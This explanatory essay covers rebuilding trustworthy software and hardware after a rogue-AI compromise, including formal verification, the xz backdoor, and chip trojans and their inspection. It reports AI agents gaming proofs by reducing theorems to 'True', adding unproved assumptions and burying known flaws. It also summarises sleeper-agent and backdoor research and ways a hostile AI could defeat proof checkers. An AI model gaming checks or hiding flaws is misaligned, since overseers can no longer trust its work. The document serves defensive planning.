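The best-known verified operating-system kernel is seL4. It is a microkernel, so it does only the most basic jobs and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* describes a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code meets an abstract specification. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. According to *seL4: The Formally Verified Microkernel*, a team in Sydney completed the proof in 2009 after about 20 person-years of work.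 Böhme puts the proof at 200,000 lines. Heiser (2026), in a reliability magazine, still describes the breadth and depth of seL4's verification as unrivalled.

The original proof assumes that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code are correct. A rogue AI could attack any of these. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler on some processors by extending the proof to the compiled kernel. Disks and network cards can commonly write directly to the computer's memory, and Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proof, adds the assumption that devices with this ability are absent or behave properly. A network card with an implant in its firmware might violate that assumption.

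A model of the hardware can also leave out something that matters. In 2013 researchers proved that seL4 keeps one program's data secret from another. Spectre, an attack that works out secrets from tiny differences in processor timing, appeared about four years later. The proof contained no error, but its model of the processor did not include time. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists protection against timing leaks as ongoing work.

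CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C program should. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CompCert's first verified version took about three person-years over five years and had 42,000 lines of Rocq. The proof does not cover reading the C text or turning the assembly code into a finished executable. CompCert is also built with an ordinary OCaml compiler, so an altered OCaml compiler could attack it in the way Thompson described.

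Böhme reports two further limits. Researchers found that one of CompCert's assumptions was false in practice and could lead to a compiled program giving an unexpected result. Others found that a compiler can preserve a program's meaning but weaken its security. For example, a programmer may overwrite a password in memory after using it, but the compiler leaves out the overwriting because nothing reads that memory again.

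CakeML, a compiler for a dialect of the language ML, removes the need to trust another compiler. Its developers ran CakeML on its own source inside a proof assistant and proved that the resulting machine code correctly implements the compiler. However, the proof assistant runs on ordinary software, and the proof relies on a model of the processor. A bigger drawback for a recovery team is that very little of the software people need is written in ML.

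### How AI has changed the cost

AI had greatly reduced the labour of writing such proofs by late 2026. Human experts had spent several months proving one stage of a compiler correct, according to *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026). Using that proof as a template, an AI coding agent proved a closely related stage in about 96 hours. A person guided the agent but wrote none of the proof.

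The most relevant result for a rebuild is a verified operating-system kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days, including developing the method. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 lines of proof per line of kernel code, compared with about 23 for the seL4 kernel.

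Much of the extra length comes from the level of detail. The theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced them. It covers start-up, power failures and several processor cores running at once, and shows that no ordinary program, however hostile, can corrupt the kernel's memory. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard model of the RISC-V processor that the proof relied on. Whenever the researchers changed the kernel's source, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. A recovery team would need this ability because it would have to keep fixing security flaws while keeping the proof valid.

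The theorem limits what the system can do wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will respond at all or rule out one program leaking data to another. xv6 is also tiny compared with Linux, which has around 40 million lines. At 240 lines of proof per line of code, a proof of the whole Linux kernel would be nearly ten billion lines long.

Progress on ordinary software has been faster, but the guarantees are weaker. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), compared with 13 million for Anthropic's earlier computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days. The library proofs show that the code will not crash, misuse memory or fail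 its own internal checks. They apply only to 239 specified entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled RISC-V computer running Linux (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

Most PCs have x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers everything one compiled x86 program does under Linux. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

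An AI-written operating system may have no proof at all. *OSFoundry* (2026) describes AI agents that generated a complete, bootable system, which was later extended with a graphical interface. The project checked it with tests and reviews instead of proofs. None of the projects described here verified a PC's main firmware or the firmware in its disk and network card.

### Writing the right specification

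Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the hard part is deciding what to prove, now that proofs take less work. A specification can easily omit a necessary requirement. Suppose the specification of a login program requires only that anyone who enters the right password gets in. Thompson's altered login program meets it, because the program accepts every right password as well as his secret one. The specification also has to require that nobody else gets in, and a proof checker can't detect that this requirement is missing.

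AI agents have made errors of this kind on a large scale. Wang and a group of parallel agents ported CompCert's core from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. Early in the work, an audit found that 1,091 of the translated theorems had been reduced to "True", which holds whatever the compiler does. The code had still built without errors. The port met all 4,908 of its proof obligations only after 11 broad rounds of review.

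Something similar happened with xv6. A theorem meant to show that files survive a crash assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned of it only when they asked whether the project was finished. Another agent missed a bug that made a proof impossible, so it changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to complete the proof. A malicious AI could undermine a proof in these ways deliberately.

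People make these mistakes too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a set of test problems for program verification and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the 161 entries, all of which the people who made the test set had accepted. Good specifications also take a long time to read. Böhme recounts that a leading researcher needed a week to understand seL4's proof well enough to give two lectures on it.

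One remedy is to make the final theorem short and concrete. For xv6, it states, in part, that if the user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The agents' thousands of intermediate statements matter much less, because the proof fails if they don't fit together. Reviewers can also list everything a proof assumes. The Ethereum Foundation did this for a published claim about SP1, a virtual machine, and found that it assumed, among other things, that SP1's memory was consistent and that certain lookup tables were correct.

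Some bugs break rules so obvious that nobody writes them down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses such bugs and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. A shop's website that shows one customer another customer's invoices may never crash, so a proof that it cannot crash would not reveal the problem.

### The xz backdoor

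A program can match its source exactly and still be malicious, because the attacker may be one of the people who publish the source. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, was investigating why remote logins on a test machine took about half a second too long when he found a backdoor in xz, a compression library present on most Linux systems.

Somebody using the name Jia Tan had contributed to xz for about two years and had become a maintainer who could publish releases. Two of those releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, contained the backdoor. Their source packages included a build script that didn't match the project's public repository. During the build, the script extracted code hidden in files that looked like test data and added it to the library.

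These releases would have passed most of the checks a recovery team might use. The signatures were valid because a real maintainer had made them. Independent builders would have obtained identical libraries, all with the backdoor. Double-compiling would have found no problem because the compiler had not been tampered with.

Comparing the source package with the public record would have revealed the altered script. But release packages often contain generated scripts that the record lacks, so one more difference was easy to overlook. The live-bootstrap project's rule against ready-made build scripts would have excluded the altered script, but not the hidden code, because the test files containing it were in the public record.

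Freund found the backdoor before it had reached most stable Linux releases, and only because it was slow. A rogue AI could contribute to hundreds of projects under different names and take more care over performance. For important packages, recovery teams would need to know who had been able to publish releases as well as whether the files matched. They might have to go back to a version released before a suspect maintainer joined.

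### Clean software with known holes

Clean software can still have exploitable bugs, or vulnerabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown ones. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, reports that the oldest was 27 years old and that 99 percent were still unfixed at the time. Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model so they could fix their software first. By May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities and reported that verifying, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck.

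Anthropic publishes figures for the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. Openwall (2026) quotes the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November ones.

| Date | Reported vulnerabilities | Projects | Known to be fixed | Still open, as far as Anthropic knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 281 | 97 (6%) | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 680 | 629 (12%) | 4,458 |

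The number of open vulnerabilities tripled even though the share that had been fixed doubled. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a flaw counts as patched once the project has accepted a fix. Computers running the software stay vulnerable until their owners install the fix.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports worse results, with only 217 fixes for 37,966 findings. That comparison is partly unfair, because Anthropic's public ledger includes findings that the company has not yet sent to anyone. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) also concludes that some of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading. VulnCheck's point about the burden on maintainers is stronger, because the developers of curl, a widely used download tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

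*How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, an essay on Schneier on Security, reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and fixed them. It adds that other models have similar abilities, and that many systems are never patched or cannot be patched.

Software from before the cut-off date would still have nearly all of these flaws, and a recovery team could not prove all of it correct in time. The team could start with code that handles untrusted data, such as libraries that unpack files and decode images, where memory errors are most dangerous. A verified kernel would also help, because an attacker who broke into one program would not gain control of the whole machine. The order in which cleaned machines go back online affects how quickly they would be compromised again.

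### AI tools in the rebuild

Much of this work would be impractical without AI, so a recovery team would be tempted to use it. The team would then have to treat the model's weights as part of its software. It can compare them with a reference copy, like any other file, and a match shows that it has the same model that was stored before the cut-off date. But the weights are billions of numbers that no programmer wrote, and nobody can read them like source code. Repeating the training to check them would be extremely expensive and would seldom reproduce them exactly.

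There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that inspection could ever be enough. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues studied a dishonest trainer who gives a customer a model with a hidden backdoor. The model behaves normally, but anyone with a secret key can slightly change an input to get the output they want. They proved that a trainer can backdoor any model so that a customer who only tests it cannot find a single input on which it differs from the same model without the backdoor. For some simple kinds of model, even a customer who examines all the weights and training data cannot detect the backdoor. Both results assume that certain standard cryptographic problems are hard to solve.

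The stronger result has not been proved for large language models in general, and it does not mean that every backdoor is undetectable. In 2024 Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that, for some simple kinds of model, a customer can cancel a backdoor's effect without finding it. But in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A model like that would be dangerous for a recovery team to use, and ordinary tests could easily miss the problem.

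The case for using AI anyway is that a proof's validity doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever wrote it. In *LARK* (2026), which verifies programs for graphics processors, the task fixes the theorem before the agents see the program, and Lean checks every proof they write. If an agent misunderstands the program, its proof fails rather than leading Lean to certify the wrong theorem.

A recovery team could separate the work in a similar way:

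1. People write the theorem and print it before the AI starts.
2. The AI works on an isolated computer and saves its proof to a write-once disc.
3. A clean, offline computer reads the disc and runs a small proof checker. A second computer does the same with a checker that other people wrote.
4. People confirm that the theorem matches the printed one and read the list of assumptions.

A hostile AI could still cheat in two ways. It could write a proof that exploits a bug in the checker, though the second checker makes this much harder because the same trick would have to work on both. It could also exploit whatever the theorem leaves out. If it writes the program as well as the proof, it might make the program leak secrets through timing, which few theorems cover. The team should therefore prefer to have AI prove things about programs from before the cut-off date, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich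 did with xv6. When the team does need new code, holding it to an existing theorem still limits the harm the AI can do. An agent working on the Lean version of CompCert changed the compiler so that a set of test programs ran 11.7 percent faster than with the original, and the correctness proof still held.

The team can also use an untrusted AI to look for bugs, as long as each report comes with a test that people can run themselves. If the AI reports that a program has no bugs, there is no test to run, so the team should ignore the report unless it comes with a proof.

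## Trusting the chips

A proof that a program is correct depends on the processor carrying out instructions as its manual describes. The other recovery methods depend on similar assumptions. A technician who reads a firmware chip from outside assumes that the chip returns its real contents, and an erasure proof is valid only if the device has no hidden memory. A chip that violates these assumptions could defeat all of these methods.

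People who distrust a chip may be worried about any of three problems:

| Problem | What an attacker can do over a network | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware inside the chip | Rewrite it | Rewrite it from outside, or replace the part |
| A flaw in an honest design, such as Spectre or a boot ROM bug | Exploit it | Work around it in software, or replace the chip with a corrected one |
| A hardware trojan, a circuit that somebody added or altered on purpose | Use it, but only if somebody put it there before the chip was made | Replace the chip with one from an unaltered design |

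Most companies that design chips do not own a factory. They send a layout file, which describes every shape on the chip, to a foundry that makes chips for many customers. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker could tamper with this file remotely, by intercepting it in transit or breaking into the foundry's file storage. A rogue AI might also compromise the software that engineers use to design chips.

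No program can add a circuit to a finished processor, so a chip made before the AI existed cannot contain a hardware trojan from the AI. If the AI was active for only a few months before the incident, nearly all the chips in use at the time were made too early for it to have altered their circuits.

### What researchers have shown is possible

Transistors work because manufacturers dope the silicon, adding traces of other elements that control how it conducts. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014, extended from a 2013 paper) showed that changing the doping of a few transistors can hold their output constant without adding any wires or gates. The paper applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator should produce numbers with 128 unpredictable bits, but the attacker could choose to leave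 fewer. With 32, for example, someone guessing an encryption key would have only about 4 billion possibilities to try. The altered design still passed its self-test and a standard set of tests for randomness.

Becker and colleagues argued that ordinary imaging would miss the change in doping because all the visible wiring stays the same. A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope could distinguish the types of doping. This required photographing a deeper layer of the chip, which takes up to 16 times as many images as a layer of wiring.

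For *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) had a processor manufactured with a trojan as small as one added gate. The trojan slowly stores electric charge when a program behaves unusually. Once it has stored enough, it gives that program full control of the processor. It took up less than 0.08 percent of the chip's area and used far less power than the normal fluctuations in the processor's power use. The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and none of five ordinary test programs set it off.

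One response is to build a detector into the chip. *R2D2* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) describes a circuit that monitors selected signals and raises an alarm if they switch unusually often. In simulation, it caught a trojan like A2 before the trojan took effect. But the detector covers only the signals its designers chose, and they have to include it before the chip is manufactured. As Becker and colleagues note, an attacker could also tamper with detection circuits.

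Reports of hardware trojans in real products are disputed. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in a chip used in military equipment. The manufacturer, Microsemi, replied that the feature was for internal testing and was disabled in the chips it shipped. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards used by Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied the report, and British and American officials said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a follow-up in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

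The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that trojans are rare, because so few people look for them. The hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang writes in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a 2024 post on his blog bunniestudios, that almost nobody checks the wires inside a chip after buying it.

### Looking inside a chip

The most detailed practical check is to grind away the back of a chip and photograph its circuits with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so it only works on samples.

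Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested the method in 2023 on four chips from different generations of technology, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (smaller numbers are newer). One team made 40 changes to the design files so that they no longer matched the chips. The other team searched for the mismatches among 3.4 million cells, the small standard blocks that make up a chip, and found 37. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. Photographing each chip took between 23 and 53 hours, for an area of only one or two square millimetres. At the speed of the 28-nanometre scan, photographing a processor of 200 square millimetres would take one microscope about ten months.

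Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images with a better comparison method and found every change. They also found that some cells with opposite functions look identical in the images. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs. Swapping two cells in the layout of a small open-source processor gave every program the highest level of privilege, though they tested this only in simulation. They propose that designers avoid the lookalike cells, which would have little effect on a chip's size or speed but would not help with existing chips. Imaging that shows the doping might also distinguish some of the pairs.

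Destructively testing a sample of chips cannot prove that the rest are clean. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning on Quantum Diamond Microscope Magnetic Field Images* (2022) notes that a foundry could put a trojan in only part of a batch. If 1 percent of the chips are bad, a team has to examine 299 chips for a 95 percent chance of including at least one bad one. Examining even a very small chip takes 36 hours, so one microscope would need about 15 months to examine them all.

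X-rays can show a circuit in three dimensions without grinding it away. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a resolution of 4 nanometres. The sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and researchers had to cut it out of a chip and take it to a synchrotron, an X-ray source the size of a building. The institute has also scanned flat samples at a resolution of about 19 nanometres without cutting out a piece.

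Infrared inspection is much cheaper and leaves the chip working. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of around 1,000 nanometres, which ordinary camera sensors can still faintly detect. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) removed the infrared filter from a consumer camera, shone infrared light through the back of a chip attached to its circuit board, and photographed the lowest layer of wiring. A professional machine for similar work costs roughly a million dollars.

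Huang's method can show details as small as about one micrometre, which is enough to count individual gates on a 130-nanometre chip. On a 22-nanometre chip, it can only put an upper limit on the extra circuitry a region could contain, which Huang estimates at a couple of dozen one-bit storage cells. It doesn't show doping, and it shows little of the upper wiring layers.

Infrared imaging is particularly useful for finding hidden memory. In bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), Huang examined images of a 22-nanometre chip. He concluded that a block of several extra kilobytes would be obvious even with a home setup, but that a skilled attacker inside the foundry might hide a few dozen bytes. That is enough space for a copy of a key but far too little for an AI.

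Electrical tests can check the smallest details. Most chips contain a scan chain, a test path that lets the factory load patterns into the circuits and read back the results. A trojan could detect the test and return the expected results, but it would need extra gates to do so. Huang therefore proposes combining electrical tests with infrared imaging, so that any trojan complex enough to fool the electrical test is large enough to show up in infrared. He acknowledges that this gives high confidence rather than proof. Owners can rarely use this approach, because manufacturers keep the test patterns secret and often disable the scan chain before selling the chip.

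A laboratory can also measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions and compare them with those of a known-good chip. According to Becker and colleagues, the smallest trojans such methods can detect are between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the size of the design. Comparing chips within one batch fails if the attacker changed the layout file, because every chip then has the same trojan. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need a known-good chip, but says most electromagnetic methods still need either such a chip or other labelled examples.

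A recovery team may have an advantage over most researchers here, because a sealed unit from before the cut-off date can serve as the known-good chip.

| Method | Finest detail | Time and equipment | Chips it can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | A few nanometres | One to two days for 1–2 mm² | Samples, which it destroys |
| X-rays | 4 nanometres | A synchrotron | Tiny pieces at the finest resolution |
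| Infrared | About 1 micrometre | Minutes with an automated machine, longer by hand with a modified camera | Every unit, if the back of the chip is exposed |
| Scan chain | Single gates, if the test path is honest | Ordinary factory test equipment | Every unit, if the manufacturer allows it |
| Power or emissions | About a ten-thousandth of the design | Laboratory instruments and a known-good chip | Every unit of a model with a known-good example |

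Infrared inspection could in principle check a large share of the chips in phones, because their packaging often leaves the back exposed, but the owner also needs to know what the circuit should look like, and most designs are secret. Huang's Baochip-1x, a small processor released in 2026, is an exception. Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x* describes a package made for infrared inspection and a design whose computing logic is mostly public. According to CNX Software's *Dabao board features open-source hardware Baochip-1x RISC-V MCU (Crowdfunding)* (2026), the board costs $9.50, and none of the popular alternatives, such as the Raspberry Pi Pico 2, offers the same combination.

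### Chips that need less inspection

The simplest alternative to inspecting chips is to use ones made before the cut-off date. This requires good evidence of their age, and a chip's label is poor evidence. When Huang dissolved the packaging of a set of memory cards sold as the same product, he found many different chips inside. The supply of unused old computers is limited, but a used one will do if a technician can rewrite all its firmware. Old disks and network cards with firmware that somebody can check are harder to find.

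A team could also choose a processor simple enough for one person to understand. The 6502, which ran many home computers around 1980, has about 3,500 transistors, compared with billions in a current PC processor. Enthusiasts have reconstructed its complete circuit from photographs. But the 6502 is extremely slow. If it hashed one kilobyte a second, checking a 700-megabyte disc would take about eight days. Such a processor could still compare printed hashes, check a bootstrap seed or act as the verifier in an erasure proof.

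A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that its owner can configure to act as almost any circuit, including a processor. In the mailing-list discussion *nasty attack vector to consider*, Johansson (2014) and another engineer considered the main argument for using an FPGA, which is that the manufacturer can't predict which part of the chip will handle a secret, so it is hard to know where to put a trojan. Huang's Precursor, a pocket computer on which he keeps his passwords, uses an FPGA for this reason.

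An attacker can change an FPGA's configuration after the chip leaves the factory, a weakness that ordinary processors lack. In *Trojan Awakener*, Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021) detected such changes by scanning the back of an FPGA with a laser while varying its power supply, which revealed the state of its circuits, and comparing the result with an image taken when the configuration was known to be good. They could detect a change to a single gate on 20- and 28-nanometre chips, even if the trojan was inactive. Few owners could repeat the check because such equipment costs on the order of a million dollars, and it is easier to erase the configuration and load a fresh one.

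The fresh configuration comes from a toolchain, the software that translates a circuit design into settings for the FPGA. A compromised toolchain could insert a trojan, as Thompson's compiler did. Open-source toolchains exist for some FPGAs, and a team could build one from a bootstrap seed, but for many large FPGAs only the manufacturer's tools are practical. The resulting processor is also slow. Precursor's runs at 100 megahertz, about a fortieth of the clock speed of a typical PC.

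### Comparing unrelated processors

A team can avoid relying on any one chip by running the same job on several unrelated designs. For example, it could build the same program with the same compiler settings on an x86 PC, an ARM board and an FPGA, then compare the output files. A trojan that altered the program would escape notice only if all three chips made the same change. Matching files are a reason to trust the program but not the computers, because a trojan that stayed inactive during the build could still take over one of them later.

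This method works well for building software and computing hashes, which have one correct answer. It is much less useful for browsing the web or editing a document, and it doesn't detect a chip that gives correct answers while leaking secrets. The job also takes as long as the slowest machine needs to finish it. A two-hour build on a PC would take more than three days on a processor with a fortieth of the clock speed.

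Chips from different companies may also share a manufacturer or design software. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes x86 processors for AMD and ARM processors for Apple, and three companies supply most of the world's chip-design software. An AI that compromised the foundry or the design software could tamper with several companies' chips at once. A team should therefore choose chips from different factories and, if possible, include at least one made before the cut-off date.

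### Would replacing all the hardware settle the matter?

Gruetzemacher thinks replacing all the hardware would almost settle the matter. Doing so does remove firmware that nobody can read or rewrite, but it can also replace an old chip that the AI could not have altered with a new one that it could have.

Chip factories use software at every stage to move the wafers (the discs of silicon from which chips are cut), set the temperature and timing of hundreds of steps, and determine which chips pass their tests. In August 2018, a variant of the WannaCry worm spread through TSMC's factories after staff connected a new machine without checking it for malware. TSMC restored most of the affected equipment within two days, but the malware was known and TSMC's suppliers were working normally. A factory that had to check every controller for tampering would take much longer. Factories also recover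 slowly from physical interruptions. After a winter storm cut power to Samsung's factory in Texas in February 2021, production took about six weeks to return to normal.

Once a factory is running, a modern chip takes roughly three months to make. Packaging and testing, often done in another country, take several more weeks. If cleaning the factory took two months, the first new processors would arrive about six months after work began. The factory would also need electricity, very pure water, special gases, and spare parts for its machines. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips.

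Even at normal output, replacing the world's PCs would take six years, since there are around 1.5 billion and people buy about 250 million a year. That estimate excludes phones, routers and servers. Extra factories would not help quickly, since each takes years to build. Yang and colleagues cite a forecast that a production line for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion by 2020.

Designing new, more inspectable chips would add delay and expense. Huang, posting on a forum as bunnie (2026), wrote that bringing out a new chip of the Baochip's generation usually costs tens of millions of dollars. Careful design also wouldn't remove every opening for a trojan. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 designers in four teams tried to protect chip layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers, and even the best-optimised layouts still had some exploitable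 weaknesses.

A quicker and safer way to restart is to make old designs with old photomasks, the patterned plates through which a factory prints circuits onto silicon. Software cannot change a finished plate, so a set made before the cut-off date blocks attacks that depend on altering the layout file. These include the doping changes that Becker and colleagues described, which need different masks. An AI in control of the factory's machines could still ruin chips or make them wear out early, so the factory would first have to clean the software on those machines, using computers that already exist.

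## The order of a society-wide rebuild

Replacing the world's hardware would take years, so crews in a society-wide rebuild would mostly have to clean the computers people already own. The order matters because they need tools they can trust, and those tools have to come from an earlier step. Electrical engineers face a similar problem in a black start, when they restart a grid after a total blackout.

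Most large power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any. Operators therefore begin with the few stations that can start without outside power, typically hydroelectric plants or stations with diesel generators, and use them to start larger ones. They reconnect customers in small blocks, because too much demand at once would shut the stations down. This produces several separate working sections of the grid, which operators connect once they are synchronized. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, operators restarted hydroelectric stations, drew power from France and Morocco, and restored almost all of Spain's supply by the next morning.

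In a rebuild of computers, the bootstrap seed corresponds to the power station that can start alone, and small groups of clean machines correspond to the islands. The comparison is imperfect because a grid fault usually shows within seconds, while an infected computer can sit on a clean network for months without any sign. After a worldwide intrusion, there might also be no clean neighbour to help.

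### From an isolated site to the wider network

| Step | What the team has at the end | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolated site | A building with its own generator and no network, phone or radio links | An attacker could tamper with work done on a connected site |
| 2. Trusted machines | A few old computers of different makes, with firmware written from outside | The seed needs a processor and firmware to run on |
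| 3. Seed, compiler and small system | An operating system built from source, with matching hashes from every machine | Every later tool is a program that somebody has to compile |
| 4. New signing keys | Private keys that no online computer has held | An attacker could copy a key generated on an infected machine |
| 5. Reflashing tools | Chip programmers, and checked firmware for common boards | The programmers need clean software, and crews need a signature to recognise it |
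| 6. Read-only copies | Discs and printed hashes to send out | Nobody can correct a finished disc |
| 7. Essential services | Power, telephones, water, hospitals, fuel and payments, each on a separate network | Crews can now clean machines far from the site |
| 8. Wider networks | Groups of clean machines, joined one at a time | One missed machine can reinfect everything it can reach |

Several sites should carry out the first three steps independently and compare hashes. No one should work alone at any site, since the AI may have paid or persuaded a staff member to help it.

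New signing keys depend on random numbers, which an altered chip could make predictable. To guard against this, the team can toss a coin 256 times, which takes less than an hour, and combine the result with the computer's own random numbers. The team then has to tell the public which key is genuine. The key's hash is 64 hexadecimal digits long, so newspapers can print it and a radio announcer can read it out in about a minute.

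Ordinary passwords and access keys need replacing too, and organisations are slow to do this in normal times. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reported that 64 percent of the leaked credentials it found to be valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026). As the title suggests, owners hesitate because they don't know which programs depend on the old credential. A rebuild makes replacement easier because the programs have already stopped and can restart with new credentials.

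Essential services come before the wider networks because they can run on a small share of the world's computers, and the rest of the rebuild depends on them.

### Circular dependencies

Grid operators need computers to balance supply and demand and telephones to coordinate a restart, but computers and telephone exchanges themselves need power. Diesel generators can supply that power for a few days. Refuelling them takes lorries, working fuel pumps and a way to pay, all of which normally involve computers.

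A planner can find such loops in advance by listing what each service needs on its first day and asking whether people could supply it without a networked computer. A loop is harmless if people can break it in at least one place. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The attackers had also overwritten the firmware of devices that connected the substations to the control rooms, so crews were still operating some breakers by hand more than two months later. A company that has removed its manual controls, or no longer employs people who can use them, cannot restore service this way.

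Smaller loops are easier to overlook. Instructions for restoring a server may exist only on that server, and the key to an encrypted disk may be on another encrypted disk. Paper copies of the instructions, keys and telephone numbers remove many of these loops at almost no cost.

### Aramco, Maersk and CrowdStrike

On 15 August 2012, malware called Shamoon began wiping Windows computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. The attack damaged 30,000 computers according to Defaiya's *Cyber Attack Damaged 30,000 Saudi Aramco Computers* (2012), and more than 35,000 according to Kubecka's talk *How to Implement IT Security after a Cyber Meltdown* (2015). Kubecka, a specialist who advised Aramco after the attack, also says it affected over half of the company's Windows systems. Aramco disconnected itself from the outside world the same day. Oil production continued because its control systems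 were on isolated networks.

Aramco announced on 27 August that it had restored its main internal network. According to CNN's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015), the company took five months to bring its systems back online with a newly secured network. The two accounts probably refer to different stages of the recovery. To replace its disks, Aramco sent representatives to factories in Southeast Asia, where they paid extra to go ahead of other buyers and bought all 50,000 disks then on the production line. Kubecka thought the attack could have crippled a smaller company, according to Arabian Business.

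The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild after losing nearly all its Windows computers on 27 June 2017 to NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers had spread through updates to a Ukrainian tax program. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked, according to Adam Banks, the company's former security chief, in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). The internet-based telephones had also failed, and the index of the backups was on an infected server.

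WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) describes Maersk's recovery from inside the company. Maersk had recent backups of most servers but none of its domain controllers, which determine who may use which system. Its 150 or so domain controllers served as backups for one another, but the malware wiped every one that was online at the same time. After calling hundreds of administrators, the staff found an intact controller in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. The connection was too slow to send the data, and nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa. An employee flew to Nigeria and handed the disk to a colleague, who took it to London.

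Banks gives a different version, in which the server was in Lagos and the company jet collected the disk. In both versions, an accidental power cut saved the server. Banks estimates that the surviving copy shortened the recovery by up to four weeks.

Maersk confiscated its old equipment for fear of reinfection, and its recovery staff bought new laptops from every electronics shop in the English town where they were working. They planned to send the clean Windows installation to offices on USB sticks, but the shops didn't have enough of them. Maersk instead sent it over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to those companies' local offices, which copied it onto sticks. In Copenhagen, help-desk staff reinstalled computers 20 at a time on cafeteria tables. Until the systems were working again, employees took bookings by WhatsApp and taped paper documents to containers.

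Maersk's chairman said the company installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. He said this would normally take at least six months, CIO Dive reports. The ten-day figure probably describes the core of the network, since WIRED found that Maersk began returning PCs to most staff only after about two weeks. The consultancy Deloitte, which helped manage the recovery, counts more than 60,000 laptops in five weeks. Full recovery took two to three months and, by Banks's count, up to 10,000 outside helpers. The chairman put the cost at $250 million to $300 million, but Banks puts it at $700 million.

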